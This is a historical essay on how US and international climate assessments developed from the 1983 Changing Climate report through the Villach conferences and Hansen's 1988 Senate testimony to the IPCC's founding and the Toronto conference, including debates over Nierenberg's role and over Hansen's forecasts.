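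A panel under Gunter Weller tried to determine whether warming from carbon dioxide was already large enough to distinguish from natural variation. Temperatures had fluctuated too much over the past century, for reasons scientists could not adequately explain, so the panel decided that the record did not yet confirm the effect.

Weller's panel also used the record to estimate climate sensitivity. The estimate depended on the preindustrial carbon dioxide level, which was uncertain. By the early 1980s the level was about 340 ppm. Because each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, a rise from 300 to 340 ppm has 18 percent of the effect of a doubling (log₂(340 ÷ 300) = 0.18). Lester Machta, a meteorologist on the committee, had a low estimate of 265 ppm, and a rise from that level to 340 ppm has 36 percent of the effect.

 

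The same observed warming therefore implies about half the sensitivity if the lower starting level of carbon dioxide is right. The panel concluded that sensitivity could be as high as 4.5 °C if carbon dioxide had started near 300 ppm, but had to be below about 3 °C if it had started well below 300 ppm and nothing else had affected temperatures. The committee kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and called the lower end more probable. The IPCC's 2021 range of 2.5 to 4 °C excludes the lowest third of the committee's range.

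### Nordhaus and Yohe's forecast

Charney's group had declined to forecast how much fuel people would burn. Most people who did forecast this assumed a fixed rate of growth. Ralph Rotty and Alvin Weinberg, of the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, used 4.3 percent a year, the same rate JASON had used to project that carbon dioxide would double by about 2035. At that rate, annual emissions grow about eightfold in fifty years.

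The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had served on Carter's Council of Economic Advisers, proposed a different method in 1982. He carried it out with another economist, Gary Yohe:

1. They identified what emissions depend on, such as population growth, economic growth and how easily people can replace carbon fuels with others.
2. They gave each variable a low, a medium and a high value, using their own judgement.
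3. They ran their model with different combinations of these values. Ten variables with three values each, for example, allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.
4. From the results they estimated how likely each future level of carbon dioxide was, and which variables mattered most.

In the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate*, Nordhaus and Yohe did not publish only their best guess because, they argued, planning for a single path leaves fewer options. They called listing several paths without their odds "a formula for frustration", because people would argue endlessly over which to take seriously.

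In the two economists' average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 ppm, roughly a doubling, around 2070. This was 35 years later than a 4.3 percent growth rate implied, and Nierenberg and colleagues find it consistent with the IPCC's 2007 projections. The odds still depended on the values the economists had chosen, and the doubling could come earlier or later than in the average case.

### Schelling's case for adaptation

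Schelling was the sole author of the chapter on society, which largely repeated the conclusions of his 1980 panel. He considered how people might respond to higher seas, including "what is protectable and what is not", and whether they would migrate. He also stressed that any forecast of the harm was highly uncertain, because the world and its problems might be very different in fifty or a hundred years.

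Uncertainty of this kind favours adapting to warming over preventing it. People can wait to decide on a sea wall until they know more about how far the sea will rise, but to prevent the warming they would have to burn less fossil fuel decades earlier. The argument is weaker where neither a sea wall nor relocation would protect people.

Schelling's chapter also covered policy options. Machta feared this would raise more questions with Congress than it settled, but colleagues reassured him that the chapter would make no recommendations. According to the minutes for March 1982, the group agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature".

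### The committee's advice

Jesse Ausubel, who had also helped Nordhaus with his model, wrote most of the ninety-page synthesis, and Nierenberg edited it. The committee called for more research on climate and on alternatives to fossil fuels, but did not recommend any near-term change in fuel use. It also suggested that governments might find it easier to start with trace gases, the greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide and water vapour. Machta had reviewed these in a new section of the report.

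In his preface, Nierenberg described the conclusions as "conservative" and called for "concern, but not panic". He also wrote that people should not ignore such problems "until the fog lifts". The executive summary contained a stronger warning: "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." Revelle had forecast 70 cm of sea-level rise, and the synthesis added that even this could worsen erosion and storm surges and make groundwater salty.

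The committee and its parent board had asked sixteen outside experts to review a draft. Most thought it balanced, but two objected for opposite reasons. One wanted the committee to do more to calm the "generally extreme visions" of the press and Congress. The other, Alvin Weinberg, who had spent his career on nuclear power, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it". He wanted the committee to state prominently that only nuclear power and conservation could seriously slow the growth of carbon dioxide over the next 75 years.

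By the time the committee published its report in October 1983, the synthetic fuels programme that had prompted the study was dead. Officials no longer faced the decision that had made the subject urgent in 1979.

### The EPA's more alarming forecast

Two days earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel of its Office of Policy Analysis and the consultant Dale Keyes. The report tested whether policies to limit fossil fuels could delay warming over the next 120 years, and whether such policies were economically and politically feasible.

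| | *Changing Climate* | EPA report |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 600 ppm around 2070 | Twice the preindustrial level by 2060 |
| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling, with the lower end more probable | 2 °C by about 2040, more than 5 °C by 2100 |
| Sea-level rise | About 70 cm in a century | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Energy policy | No near-term change | No near-term change |

Nierenberg and colleagues write that the EPA's figures were much higher for every period. That is clear for temperature, but the projected dates for carbon dioxide doubling are only about ten years apart, and Revelle's estimate of a 70 cm rise in sea level falls within the EPA's range.

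Seidel and Keyes found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference. It would reduce the projected warming from 5 °C to 3.5 °C, but they considered it economically and politically infeasible. They judged milder measures, which would include an ordinary fuel tax, too weak to delay or reduce the warming significantly. They concluded that the government should speed up research on climate sensitivity and on adapting to a warmer climate.

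Seidel and Keyes made a more alarming forecast but gave much the same advice. They expected so much warming that no measure they thought governments would accept could prevent most of it. Their conclusion depended as much on politics as on physics, because they estimated that the ban would avoid nearly a third of the warming.

*Changing Climate* launched with a dinner in Washington and extensive press coverage. The *New York Times* printed the executive summary almost word for word the next day. Reagan administration officials attacked the EPA report as "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Gizmodo, which later interviewed Seidel. Smagorinsky told an audience in Ohio that the EPA had been "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The president's science adviser, George Keyworth, cited *Changing Climate* against the EPA report, although neither report had called for an immediate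 change in energy policy.

### Did Nierenberg play down the danger?

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree on the need to limit carbon dioxide. In their view, Nierenberg deliberately wrote the summary and conclusions to favour the two economists over the physical scientists. They believed he considered carbon dioxide a minor problem to which people would easily adapt, and implied that politics had influenced him.

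Archival records contradict several parts of this account. Suomi first chose Nierenberg a year before Ronald Reagan's election, and the Board confirmed him while Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress. The three historians had suggested that Nierenberg's conservative politics and his place on Reagan's transition team helped to explain his selection. Congress had ordered a study of economic effects, and Schelling had already led an Academy panel on them, but the historians found the presence of two economists striking and attributed it to Nierenberg.

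Their evidence that Nierenberg pressed doubts on his colleagues came from a discussion of ocean circulation in December 1980. They thought he had promoted a theory that made warming seem less serious, and that the others had answered that most oceanographers disagreed. According to the minutes, Nierenberg himself said that most oceanographers disagreed, and he called the theory "speculative".

Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues also traced the disputed findings in the executive summary to the report's chapters. The forecast of slower carbon dioxide growth came from Nordhaus and Yohe, the lower estimate of climate sensitivity from Weller's panel, and the sea-level forecast from Revelle. The first 13 of the summary's 21 paragraphs dealt only with science. This is good evidence that William Nierenberg did not invent the reassuring findings.

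Scientists largely agreed that carbon dioxide would cause substantial warming, and Nierenberg's committee accepted this. There is much less evidence that they agreed on limiting emissions, which is the consensus he would have defied. The JASON, Charney and Schelling groups had not recommended limits, and scientists who met at Villach in Austria had recently called a plan to control carbon dioxide "premature". However, these groups were not fully independent. Nierenberg had helped write the JASON report, and he, Revelle, Woodwell and Smagorinsky had all served on Schelling's panel. The EPA's similar advice is stronger evidence that support for limits was not widespread, because Seidel and Keyes forecast much greater warming.

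The historian Spencer Weart takes a position between the two sides. In Hamblin's roundtable, he wrote that the executive summary was biased to "take the sting out" of scientists' agreement that warming posed a severe risk, and that this had important political consequences. He was influenced by *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Oreskes and Conway documented how, in 1983, Nierenberg helped change the summary of an acid rain report after the Reagan administration asked for a less urgent tone. Weart acknowledged that Oreskes and Conway could not prove Nierenberg had deliberately distorted the climate report. The acid rain case makes the charge more plausible, but it is not evidence of what he did on a different committee.

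The surviving papers, which come from the chairman's files, cannot settle the question of emphasis. Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that the reviewers saw, so nobody can trace how the wording changed in the last months before publication. No replies from the committee to any of the reviewers survive, so the lack of a reply to Weinberg does not show that the committee ignored him, which is what Oreskes, Conway and Shindell inferred.

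The evidence that the members agreed with the synthesis is also incomplete. Nierenberg wrote in the preface that they could endorse it "wholeheartedly", and Perry said in 2007 that he remembered no explicit objections, but both men had helped to produce the report. Still, the minutes record no particular difficulty in reaching agreement, and no member is known to have dissented from the report's main conclusions.

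## What did the 1985 Villach conference change?

In October 1985, two years after *Changing Climate* advised the US government to wait, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and urged governments to take greenhouse gases into account in their policies. They also suggested that the world might need a treaty. Their estimates of future warming were much the same as those of earlier panels, so it is not obvious why their advice was so different.

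### The first Villach meeting

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency that links national weather services, held the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in February 1979. WMO's executive committee wanted to know whether ministers should meet to agree on international action. The conference recommended more research instead. WMO then started the World Climate Programme with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies.

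In November 1980 the three organisations invited experts to Villach to assess what scientists knew about carbon dioxide. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, chaired the meeting, and WMO published the findings as *On the assessment of the role of CO² on climate variations* (1981). According to Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (1997), the experts thought serious effects were likely enough to justify an international research programme, but that it was too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide because too much was still uncertain.

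Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who attended, later told the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, that the conference was when scientists "convinced themselves that this was serious". On the train home, Bolin and other participants discussed the need for a broader, more international assessment.

### The 1985 conference

UNEP paid for most of that assessment, and Bolin directed the work in Stockholm from 1982. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an ICSU committee, published the report in 1986, but its conclusions were already available to the scientists who met at Villach in October 1985. WMO's *Report of the International Conference* (1986) gives the dates of the meeting as 9 to 15 October.

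The 89 participants attended as individuals, and the organisers asked them to "shed their national policy perspectives". Some were climate scientists. Others were biologists, engineers and government scientists with little previous involvement in the subject. James Bruce, the head of Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service, chaired the conference. He told Franz that they spent one day on the science and that there was very little dissent.

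The scientists at Villach began their closing statement by noting that governments were planning dams, irrigation and coastal defences as if the future climate would resemble the past, which was "no longer a good assumption". They pointed out that burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also reduce greenhouse gases. Some warming now seemed inevitable, but energy policy could greatly affect its rate and extent. They warned that in the first half of the twenty-first century, a rise in temperature "could occur which is greater than any in man's history".

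The scientists asked governments to consider these findings when making policy on development and emissions. They wanted the three sponsors to set up a small task force, arrange regular assessments and, if necessary, begin considering a global convention. They did not propose a limit on emissions, but apart from the 1977 panel's call for energy conservation, no earlier American assessment had asked governments for as much.

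### How trace gases brought the date forward

Shortly before the SCOPE team finished its work, Ramanathan and colleagues published a paper showing that trace gases such as methane, nitrous oxide and CFCs could together be as important as carbon dioxide. Bruce called this "the biggest buzz of the conference".

The SCOPE report estimated that atmospheric carbon dioxide alone would double by about 2050 if emissions were high, and only after 2100 if they were low. With other greenhouse gases included, the combined effect could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide as early as the 2020s. The conference gave the date as 2030.

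The date moved so far because, by the report's estimate, trace gases added about half as much warming as carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide then has to supply only two-thirds of the effect of a doubling, which takes a rise of 59 percent (2^(2/3) = 1.59) instead of 100 percent. A smaller meeting at Villach in 1983 had forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 430 to 450 ppm by 2025, about 70 percent above the preindustrial level. That forecast was slightly too high. All Our Yesterdays (2026), a blog on climate history, gives the level in October 2025 as 425 ppm.

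Estimates of the trace gas effect varied. The SCOPE report put the effect of the other gases at half that of carbon dioxide, while the conference statement described them as already almost as important. A UNEP paper on the ozone layer said their effect might even be greater than that of carbon dioxide. In 1990 the IPCC attributed about 60 percent of the added heating over the previous 200 years to carbon dioxide and 40 percent to everything else. This meant the other gases had contributed about two-thirds as much as carbon dioxide, somewhat more than SCOPE's estimate but less than the conference statement implied.

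The gases might reach this level in 2030, though much of the warming would come later because the oceans would delay it. The participants still remembered the date as a shock. Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who helped edit the SCOPE report, recalled that a problem people had thought was a hundred years away was now "coming within the next generation".

### Had the science changed?

Franz compared the conclusions of the SCOPE report and the Villach conference with those of earlier assessments and found that the science had hardly changed. Her finding is evidence against the common view that Villach made climate change a political issue because scientists had reached a new consensus.

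| Assessment | Warming for a doubling | Date of doubling | Advice on policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | About 2030 to 2050 if fuel use grew by 2 to 4 percent a year (carbon dioxide alone) | None |
| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C, lower end more probable | Around 2070 (carbon dioxide alone) | More research, no near-term change in fuel use |
| SCOPE report, 1986 | 1.5 to 5.5 °C | 2050 to after 2100 (carbon dioxide alone); as early as the 2020s (all gases) | Data on trace gases inadequate for deciding how to limit them |
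| Villach statement, 1985 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | As early as 2030 (all gases) | Take the findings into account; consider a convention if necessary |

The SCOPE report gave a wider range for warming than Charney's and projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than the 1980 Villach meeting had. The finding on trace gases was not new. Scientists had published on them since 1975, and *Changing Climate* had discussed them.

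Even the conference's date for the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide was not new. Nordhaus and Yohe had projected the doubling for 2070. Including other trace gases made the date earlier, about the same as JASON's 1979 estimate, but when JASON made that estimate, no panel had proposed a treaty.

Franz attributes the new advice partly to the participants' independence. They did not answer to a government department or legislature, and they considered the whole world's interests instead of one country's. The committee behind *Changing Climate*, by contrast, was working for Congress, which had asked it about fuels. Their independence helps explain why the Villach participants differed from the American panels. However, the 1980 meeting had the same three international sponsors and asked only for research, so something else must have changed by 1985.

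One difference was the sponsors' aims. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, urged the participants to recommend an international committee on greenhouse gases and called for a wider debate on the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption". UNEP had completed negotiations in March 1985 on the Vienna Convention, a first agreement to protect the ozone layer, and Tolba hoped to follow it with one on climate.

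Thomas Malone's change of mind is good evidence that the ozone agreement mattered. Malone, an American who had taken part in the Academy's 1983 study, *Changing Climate*, had urged Congress to be cautious in 1984. At Villach he announced "a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago" and said it was time to start framing a convention. He called the importance of trace gases a surprise, but the 1983 study had already covered them. He also pointed to the ozone agreement as a sign that people had begun to see how human activities could change the whole planet. *Changing Climate* had listed ozone among the problems on which countries needed decades to make even modest progress, and the Vienna Convention made this look too pessimistic.

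The participants' backgrounds probably mattered too. Many of those who did not work on climate were surprised by the findings, and some had practical decisions to make. An official from Alberta had asked Bruce whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by rescuing farms from drought if the area was going to stay dry. People with such questions had reason to care about even an uncertain forecast for 2030.

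Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, argues that scientists at Villach reached the first international consensus that climate change was serious. He judges that the evidence at the 1979 World Climate Conference was enough to arouse interest but not serious international concern. The conference's declaration supports him, since it stated only that gradual warming from carbon dioxide "appears plausible". *Setting the stage* (2014), a chapter in a history of climate governance, instead dates the consensus to the 1979 conference.

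Agrawala's claim holds if consensus means that scientists from many countries agreed that governments should start thinking about policy. It is much weaker as a claim about physics, because the central estimates were already several years old and the 1980 meeting had judged the possible effects serious. Agrawala also quotes the Villach scientists as writing that record warming "would" occur, when they wrote "could".

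Officials from the US Department of Energy at the conference thought the uncertainties were still too great and wanted a weaker statement, although attendees disagree about how openly they objected. The British climate scientist Tom Wigley later called Villach a "waffly non-event" whose influence others had grossly exaggerated, according to All Our Yesterdays.

Franz relied partly on interviews from 1997, when participants knew how important the subject had become. The strongest part of her case is her comparison of the written conclusions, which does not depend on their memories. But the comparison understates a change she notes herself. By 1985 scientists had better methods and reported similar results with more confidence, which could reasonably affect their advice even though the numbers stayed the same.

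### The advisory group and the Brundtland report

The organisers did little to publicise the conference, and the press ignored it, but its conclusions reached governments by other routes. US Energy Department officials went home and complained loudly that the Villach group was too unrepresentative to set the terms for international action. Their complaints drew attention to the report in Washington.

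In July 1986, WMO, UNEP and ICSU created the task force the scientists had asked for, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each organisation chose two of its six members, who included Bolin and Syukuro Manabe, whose models Charney's group had used. Bolin told Agrawala that he was ambivalent about the group because it had "no money and no muscle". It had no precise mandate, and did not have to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies.

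Another member, Gordon Goodman of the Beijer Institute in Stockholm, got money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987. He organised them with George Woodwell, who had opposed the US synthetic fuels programme, and Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. About fifty experts met at Villach that autumn to discuss how warming would affect different regions. In November a smaller group, including government officials, met at Bellagio in Italy to discuss policy.

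The Bellagio group wanted to give governments a standard for judging their own policies. It began with how much change people and nature could tolerate, and worked back to emissions:

1. **Rate of warming.** Ecologists had studied how quickly tree species could spread to new areas as the climate changed. On this basis the group proposed a limit of 0.1 °C per decade. At that rate the world would take 300 years to warm by 3 °C.
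2. **Rate of sea-level rise.** The group proposed a maximum of between 20 and 50 mm per decade, drawing on evidence of how well countries could cope with higher seas.
3. **Emissions.** To keep warming to 0.1 °C per decade, the world might have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66 percent. Even a limit of 0.2 °C would require cuts of 50 to 66 percent in the other gases, which the group thought possible with existing technology.

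Some participants preferred to limit total warming to 2 °C above the preindustrial level, according to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026). The group listed five ways to reduce carbon dioxide, including using energy more efficiently, ending deforestation and disposing of the gas in the deep ocean. It concluded that the world could not meet the stricter limit without burning much less fossil fuel. Trace gases had made the problem seem urgent in 1985, but the policy debate had since returned to carbon dioxide.

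Agrawala objects that ecosystems and societies differ too much for a single limit to apply to all of them. He also argues that how much warming people should tolerate is a value judgement, which scientists had no special qualification to make. This is a fair objection to presenting 0.1 °C as a scientific result. But governments had to make some such judgement to choose a target, and the workshops at least showed what a given choice would mean for emissions.

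The conclusions of the 1985 conference reached far more people through *Our Common Future* (1987), the report of a United Nations commission on environment and development. The publisher reprinted it six times that year. It is usually called the Brundtland report, after Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became Norway's prime minister while she chaired the commission. The report's account of climate change came almost entirely from Villach. Goodman was one of the commission's special advisers on energy, and several of his colleagues credit him with drafting the passages on climate. At the commission's public hearings in 1986, Canada offered to host a conference on the atmosphere, which took place in Toronto in 1988.

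### Why governments created their own panel

After Villach, Tolba consulted WMO and ICSU about a climate convention and wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action. American agencies discussed his letter in 1986 but could not agree on a reply. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the idea of a convention but wanted governments to take part in an assessment of the science first. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and did not justify expensive policies.

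The Energy Department rejected the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry was another reason. The department had been working on its own climate assessment, had competed with the international project for scientists, and had tried with little success to promote its work at Villach.

The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. Unlike an ordinary international assessment, whose members are scientists from different countries, an intergovernmental one has states as members, and they nominate the scientists and approve the results. WMO's governing bodies adopted the idea in May and June 1987, and UNEP's then supported it. The new panel, the IPCC, held its first session in November 1988 and elected Bolin as chairman.

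WMO made its decision months before the Bellagio workshop and a year before the Toronto conference. This contradicts an account by Oppenheimer, in which Bellagio led to Toronto and Toronto gave impetus to the IPCC.

Many historians agree that governments wanted more control. Pearce and Mahony (2023) write that various US departments wanted to oversee assessments with such large consequences. Allan (2014), in an annotated bibliography on climate governance, reports the view that the panel was meant to "reassert governmental control". Officials had worried about the advisory group because it relied on private foundations and had links to environmental campaigners. The United States also wanted to prevent Tolba from dominating climate negotiations as he had dominated the ozone negotiations.

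The American Institute of Physics goes further, describing the Reagan administration as the panel's principal architect. It argues that the rules, which required every participating government to accept the wording of the panel's reports, were meant to paralyse it. Agrawala's evidence suggests that some officials wanted to buy time, while others thought a convention would be easier to negotiate once governments had assessed the science together. He admits that much of the American planning remains "shrouded in mystery", so it is hard to say which motive mattered most.

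There was also a better reason to involve governments. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that the world needed another assessment, Bolin replied that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part in. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's history, treats this concern as an important motive alongside American politics. The advisory group's six experts could not represent every country or every discipline that climate change involved. The group met for the last time in 1990.

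Agrawala considers whether governments could have skipped the IPCC and signed a basic convention soon after Villach. He thinks the science was at least as strong as the science on ozone had been when countries signed the Vienna Convention. But no group of influential governments favoured a treaty, and any serious agreement would affect the energy supply of whole economies. Jean Ripert, who chaired the later negotiations on a climate convention, told him that the IPCC had helped to build support. Many government officials learned about the problem by taking part in its work and became more willing to negotiate.

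## Why did climate change become a political issue in 1988?

When the World Meteorological Organization decided in 1987 to create the IPCC, climate change was still mainly a subject for scientists and a few officials. A year later it was on front pages and the evening news, and a conference in Toronto had called for a 20 percent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Scientists had learned little during that year that could explain the change. A drought, a Senate hearing and several years of preparation by scientists and campaigners explain most of it, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

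Franz uses the political scientist John Kingdon's definition, under which an issue is on the political agenda when it is getting serious attention from officials, legislators and people close to them, such as lobbyists, academics and journalists. By this standard, climate change was barely on the American agenda before 1988.

### The hearings that few people noticed

James Hansen, whose model had given Charney's group its upper bound, testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1986, at hearings that also covered the ozone layer. Newspapers reported some of the findings. In January 1987 the geochemist Wallace Broecker told senators that he had come "as sort of the prophet" and that harsh changes were coming whatever laws they passed. Hansen testified again on 9 November 1987, to the Senate energy committee, and got very little coverage.

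*The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book on climate change, collects several accounts of the November hearing. The day was cold and wet, and Hansen concluded that nobody would pay attention to hearings on warming unless Congress held them in summer. Journalists knew about the subject, since *Time* had put it on its cover three weeks earlier. But Hansen's earlier testimony was harder to report because he had spent much of it on methods and gaps in knowledge.

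### The hearing of 23 June 1988

By June 1988 much of the United States was in its worst drought since the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. The Mississippi fell so low that barges ran aground, 1,100 of them near Memphis by one count and 3,700 in all by another. On the day of the hearing, the temperature in Washington reached about 100 °F (38 °C).

Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, organised the hearing. He told reporters to expect a major statement and moved Hansen to the top of the witness list in case the television cameras left early. In 2007, Wirth said on American public television that he had chosen the date because he expected it to be hot, and that "we" had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail. He withdrew the story in 2015, when the *Washington Post* concluded that the timetable for a bill had determined the date.

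Hansen recalled in 2000 that after the November hearing he had talked with a committee aide about holding the next one in summer, so the season was probably deliberate. The climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth had picked 23 June as the anniversary of Washington's hottest day. That reason is doubtful, because 23 June 1988 was itself the hottest 23 June the city had recorded. Wirth seems to be the only source for the story about the windows.

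In *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, Hansen (2021) describes working on his testimony in a hotel room the night before he gave it and finishing it the next morning during a meeting at NASA headquarters. Ichtiaque Rasool, who had calculated with Schneider in 1971 that aerosols could trigger an ice age, told the meeting that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have already detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a respectable scientist who was about to do so.

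According to the transcript, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he drew three conclusions:

1. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since measurements with instruments began, about a century earlier.
2. The warming was now large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence".
3. The greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

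### What Hansen was 99 percent sure of

Hansen said he was 99 percent confident that the warming was a real trend, but he did not put a number on his confidence about its cause.

By 1988 the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. A single year typically differs from that average by 0.13 °C, the standard deviation, so the warming was about three standard deviations (0.4 ÷ 0.13 = 3.1). If natural fluctuations follow a normal distribution, a warm fluctuation at least that large has about a 0.1 percent chance of occurring. Hansen allowed for a 1 percent chance, about ten times higher.

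The weak point is the assumption that those thirty years showed the full range of natural variation. The world had warmed by a similar amount between 1885 and 1940, when people had added much less carbon dioxide, and scientists could not fully explain why. If the climate can drift that far by itself over several decades, the chance of a natural warming was higher than 1 percent.

Hansen used separate evidence to connect the trend with greenhouse gases. His model produced about as much warming as had been observed. The stratosphere, the layer above about ten miles, seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed, as theory predicted. Warming also appeared to be greater over land than over open ocean, and greater in winter than in summer. He told the senators that the signal in these details was "at best just beginning to emerge". He then concluded that, in his opinion, "the greenhouse effect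 has been detected, and it is changing our climate now".

Many reports merged Hansen's claim that temperatures were rising with his claim about the cause. The Daily Herald wrote that he saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame the buildup of gases, and the *New York Times* reported that he was 99 percent certain of the cause. An editor's note to *Endless Summer* (Revkin, 2008), a republished 1988 magazine report, gives the narrower meaning of his certainty, that a persistent rise in temperature was occurring. Hansen bears some of the blame, because he moved quickly from the trend to its cause and afterwards told reporters that it was "time to stop waffling". In his memoirs he still praises the *New York Times* article as an accurate account of his message.

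Hansen told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". The other common mistake was to say that he had blamed the drought on warming, and Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* repeated it twenty years later. He had claimed that warming would make hot summers more likely. He counted a summer as hot if it was as warm as the hottest third of summers from 1950 to 1980, so the chance of a hot summer in that period was 33 percent. In his model, the chance in Washington rose to between 55 and 70 percent by the 1990s. On television that Sunday he explained this with two large dice. The one for the old climate had two red sides for hot summers, and the one for the end of the century had four.

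But Hansen had also said that his model tended to produce extra warming in the Midwest and Southeast, where the drought was. He suggested that the Atlantic was warming more slowly than the land, which changed the winds. He later called this a mistake, because the model did not simulate ocean currents and was too coarse for regional detail.

### How other scientists reacted

In 1989 *Science* published Richard Kerr's report on the reaction to Hansen's testimony, headlined "Hansen vs. the World". The headline fits the dispute over whether human-made warming had been detected, where Hansen had gone further than most of his colleagues. Syukuro Manabe, who testified beside him, did not say that such warming had begun.

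In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, Schneider said scientists would need "another decade or possibly 2" to be sure they had detected the effect of greenhouse gases. They had to see whether the warmth of the 1980s continued, and they lacked good data on other possible causes, such as changes in the sun and dust. But he thought there was reason for concern even without detection, based mainly on the physics of how the gases trap heat, which scientists had tested in many other ways.

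Some critics doubted the temperature record itself, because cities had grown up around many thermometers and warmed them. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, wrote in the *Washington Post* in January 1989 that there might have been no global warming "to speak of" in the past century. He cited Tom Karl, a government scientist who had better access to rural weather stations. Karl and the British climatologist Phil Jones had found that Hansen's group overestimated warming in the United States by about 0.3 °C. When Schneider applied this correction to the whole world, which was almost certainly too harsh, Hansen's figure for the century fell from 0.8 to 0.5 °C, so most of the warming remained. Karl thought it very unlikely that the error was as large as the warming.

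The argument over what caused the drought was even less useful. Kevin Trenberth and colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research calculated that unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific had probably shifted the jet stream and kept storms away from the United States. Newspapers reported that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought, although Hansen had never claimed it had. At a National Academy meeting, Jerome Namias, a respected weather forecaster, was so angry about Hansen's testimony that Broecker phoned Hansen to ask for a written clarification. Hansen refused, partly because he feared that admitting even a minor flaw would cast doubt on everything else he had said.

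Many scientists also disliked the publicity. Weart's *The Discovery of Global Warming* describes scientists' disgust at colleagues who prepared catchy one-line statements for journalists. One respected scientist accused them of publishing "fiction" to impress the people who controlled research money.

Objections to the forecast were different because nobody could check it yet. Hansen had shown three scenarios for the growth of greenhouse gases: business as usual (A), an intermediate case (B), and drastic cuts that stopped the gases from increasing after 2000 (C). Schneider estimated that projections of the gases were uncertain by a factor of about three, and the climate's response by a factor of two to three. Together, these made the projected warming uncertain by a factor of six to nine, so most assessments allowed for 1 to 10 °C of warming by 2100.

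Michaels later called the forecast "an astounding failure". In a passage quoted by Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, he said the model had predicted 0.45 °C of warming from 1988 to 1997, but the world had warmed by only 0.11 °C. The prediction he cited amounts to 0.5 °C per decade, far more than scenario B projected, so he seems to have judged Hansen by the highest of the three scenarios. Nine years is also a short period for testing a forecast, because single years commonly vary by 0.13 °C.

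The climate science blog RealClimate concluded from thirty years of data, in *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), that Hansen was right to say greenhouse warming had been detected, but that his forecast was too warm. Greenhouse gases and other influences on climate added less heat than his scenario B assumed, partly because countries restricted CFCs. With the real figures, his model would have forecast warming of 0.20 to 0.22 °C per decade, close to what happened, instead of about 0.28 °C. The model's climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C was also probably too high, and 3.6 °C would have fitted better.

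The critics were therefore reasonable to ask for more data in 1988, though Hansen's conclusion turned out to be correct. Scientists continued to disagree about how serious the problem was. Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione (1992), in *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change*, surveyed 118 scientists and found at least three points of view. One broadly matched the IPCC's conclusions, another discounted the threat, and a third stressed the uncertainty.

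### The Toronto conference

Four days after Hansen testified, a conference on the atmosphere opened in Toronto. Canadian officials had been planning it since 1986. Franz counts 341 delegates from 46 countries. They included 138 politicians, ambassadors, officials and advisers, 73 physical scientists, 30 social scientists, 50 people from industry and energy, and 50 environmental activists. Only about a fifth of the delegates were physical scientists, whereas most of the participants at Villach in 1985 had been scientists.

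The World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere (1988) said in its closing statement that humanity was carrying out an uncontrolled experiment "whose ultimate consequences could be second only to a global nuclear war". The comparison with nuclear war covered ozone loss, acid rain and toxic chemicals as well as warming. In 1957, Revelle and Suess had also written that humanity was carrying out an experiment, but they did not suggest that it could end in catastrophe.

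The delegates expected warming of 1.5 to 4.5 °C before the middle of the twenty-first century. The Charney group had given this range for eventual warming, but the delegates attached a date to it, even though they noted elsewhere that effects could lag behind emissions by decades.

Earlier assessments had asked governments for research or attention. The main thing the Toronto conference added was a target. As "an initial global goal", the delegates called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 percent from their 1988 level by 2005, with industrial countries leading. Half of the cut would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing energy sources. The delegates also wanted a global convention and a fund for protecting the atmosphere, financed partly by a levy on fossil fuels in industrial countries.

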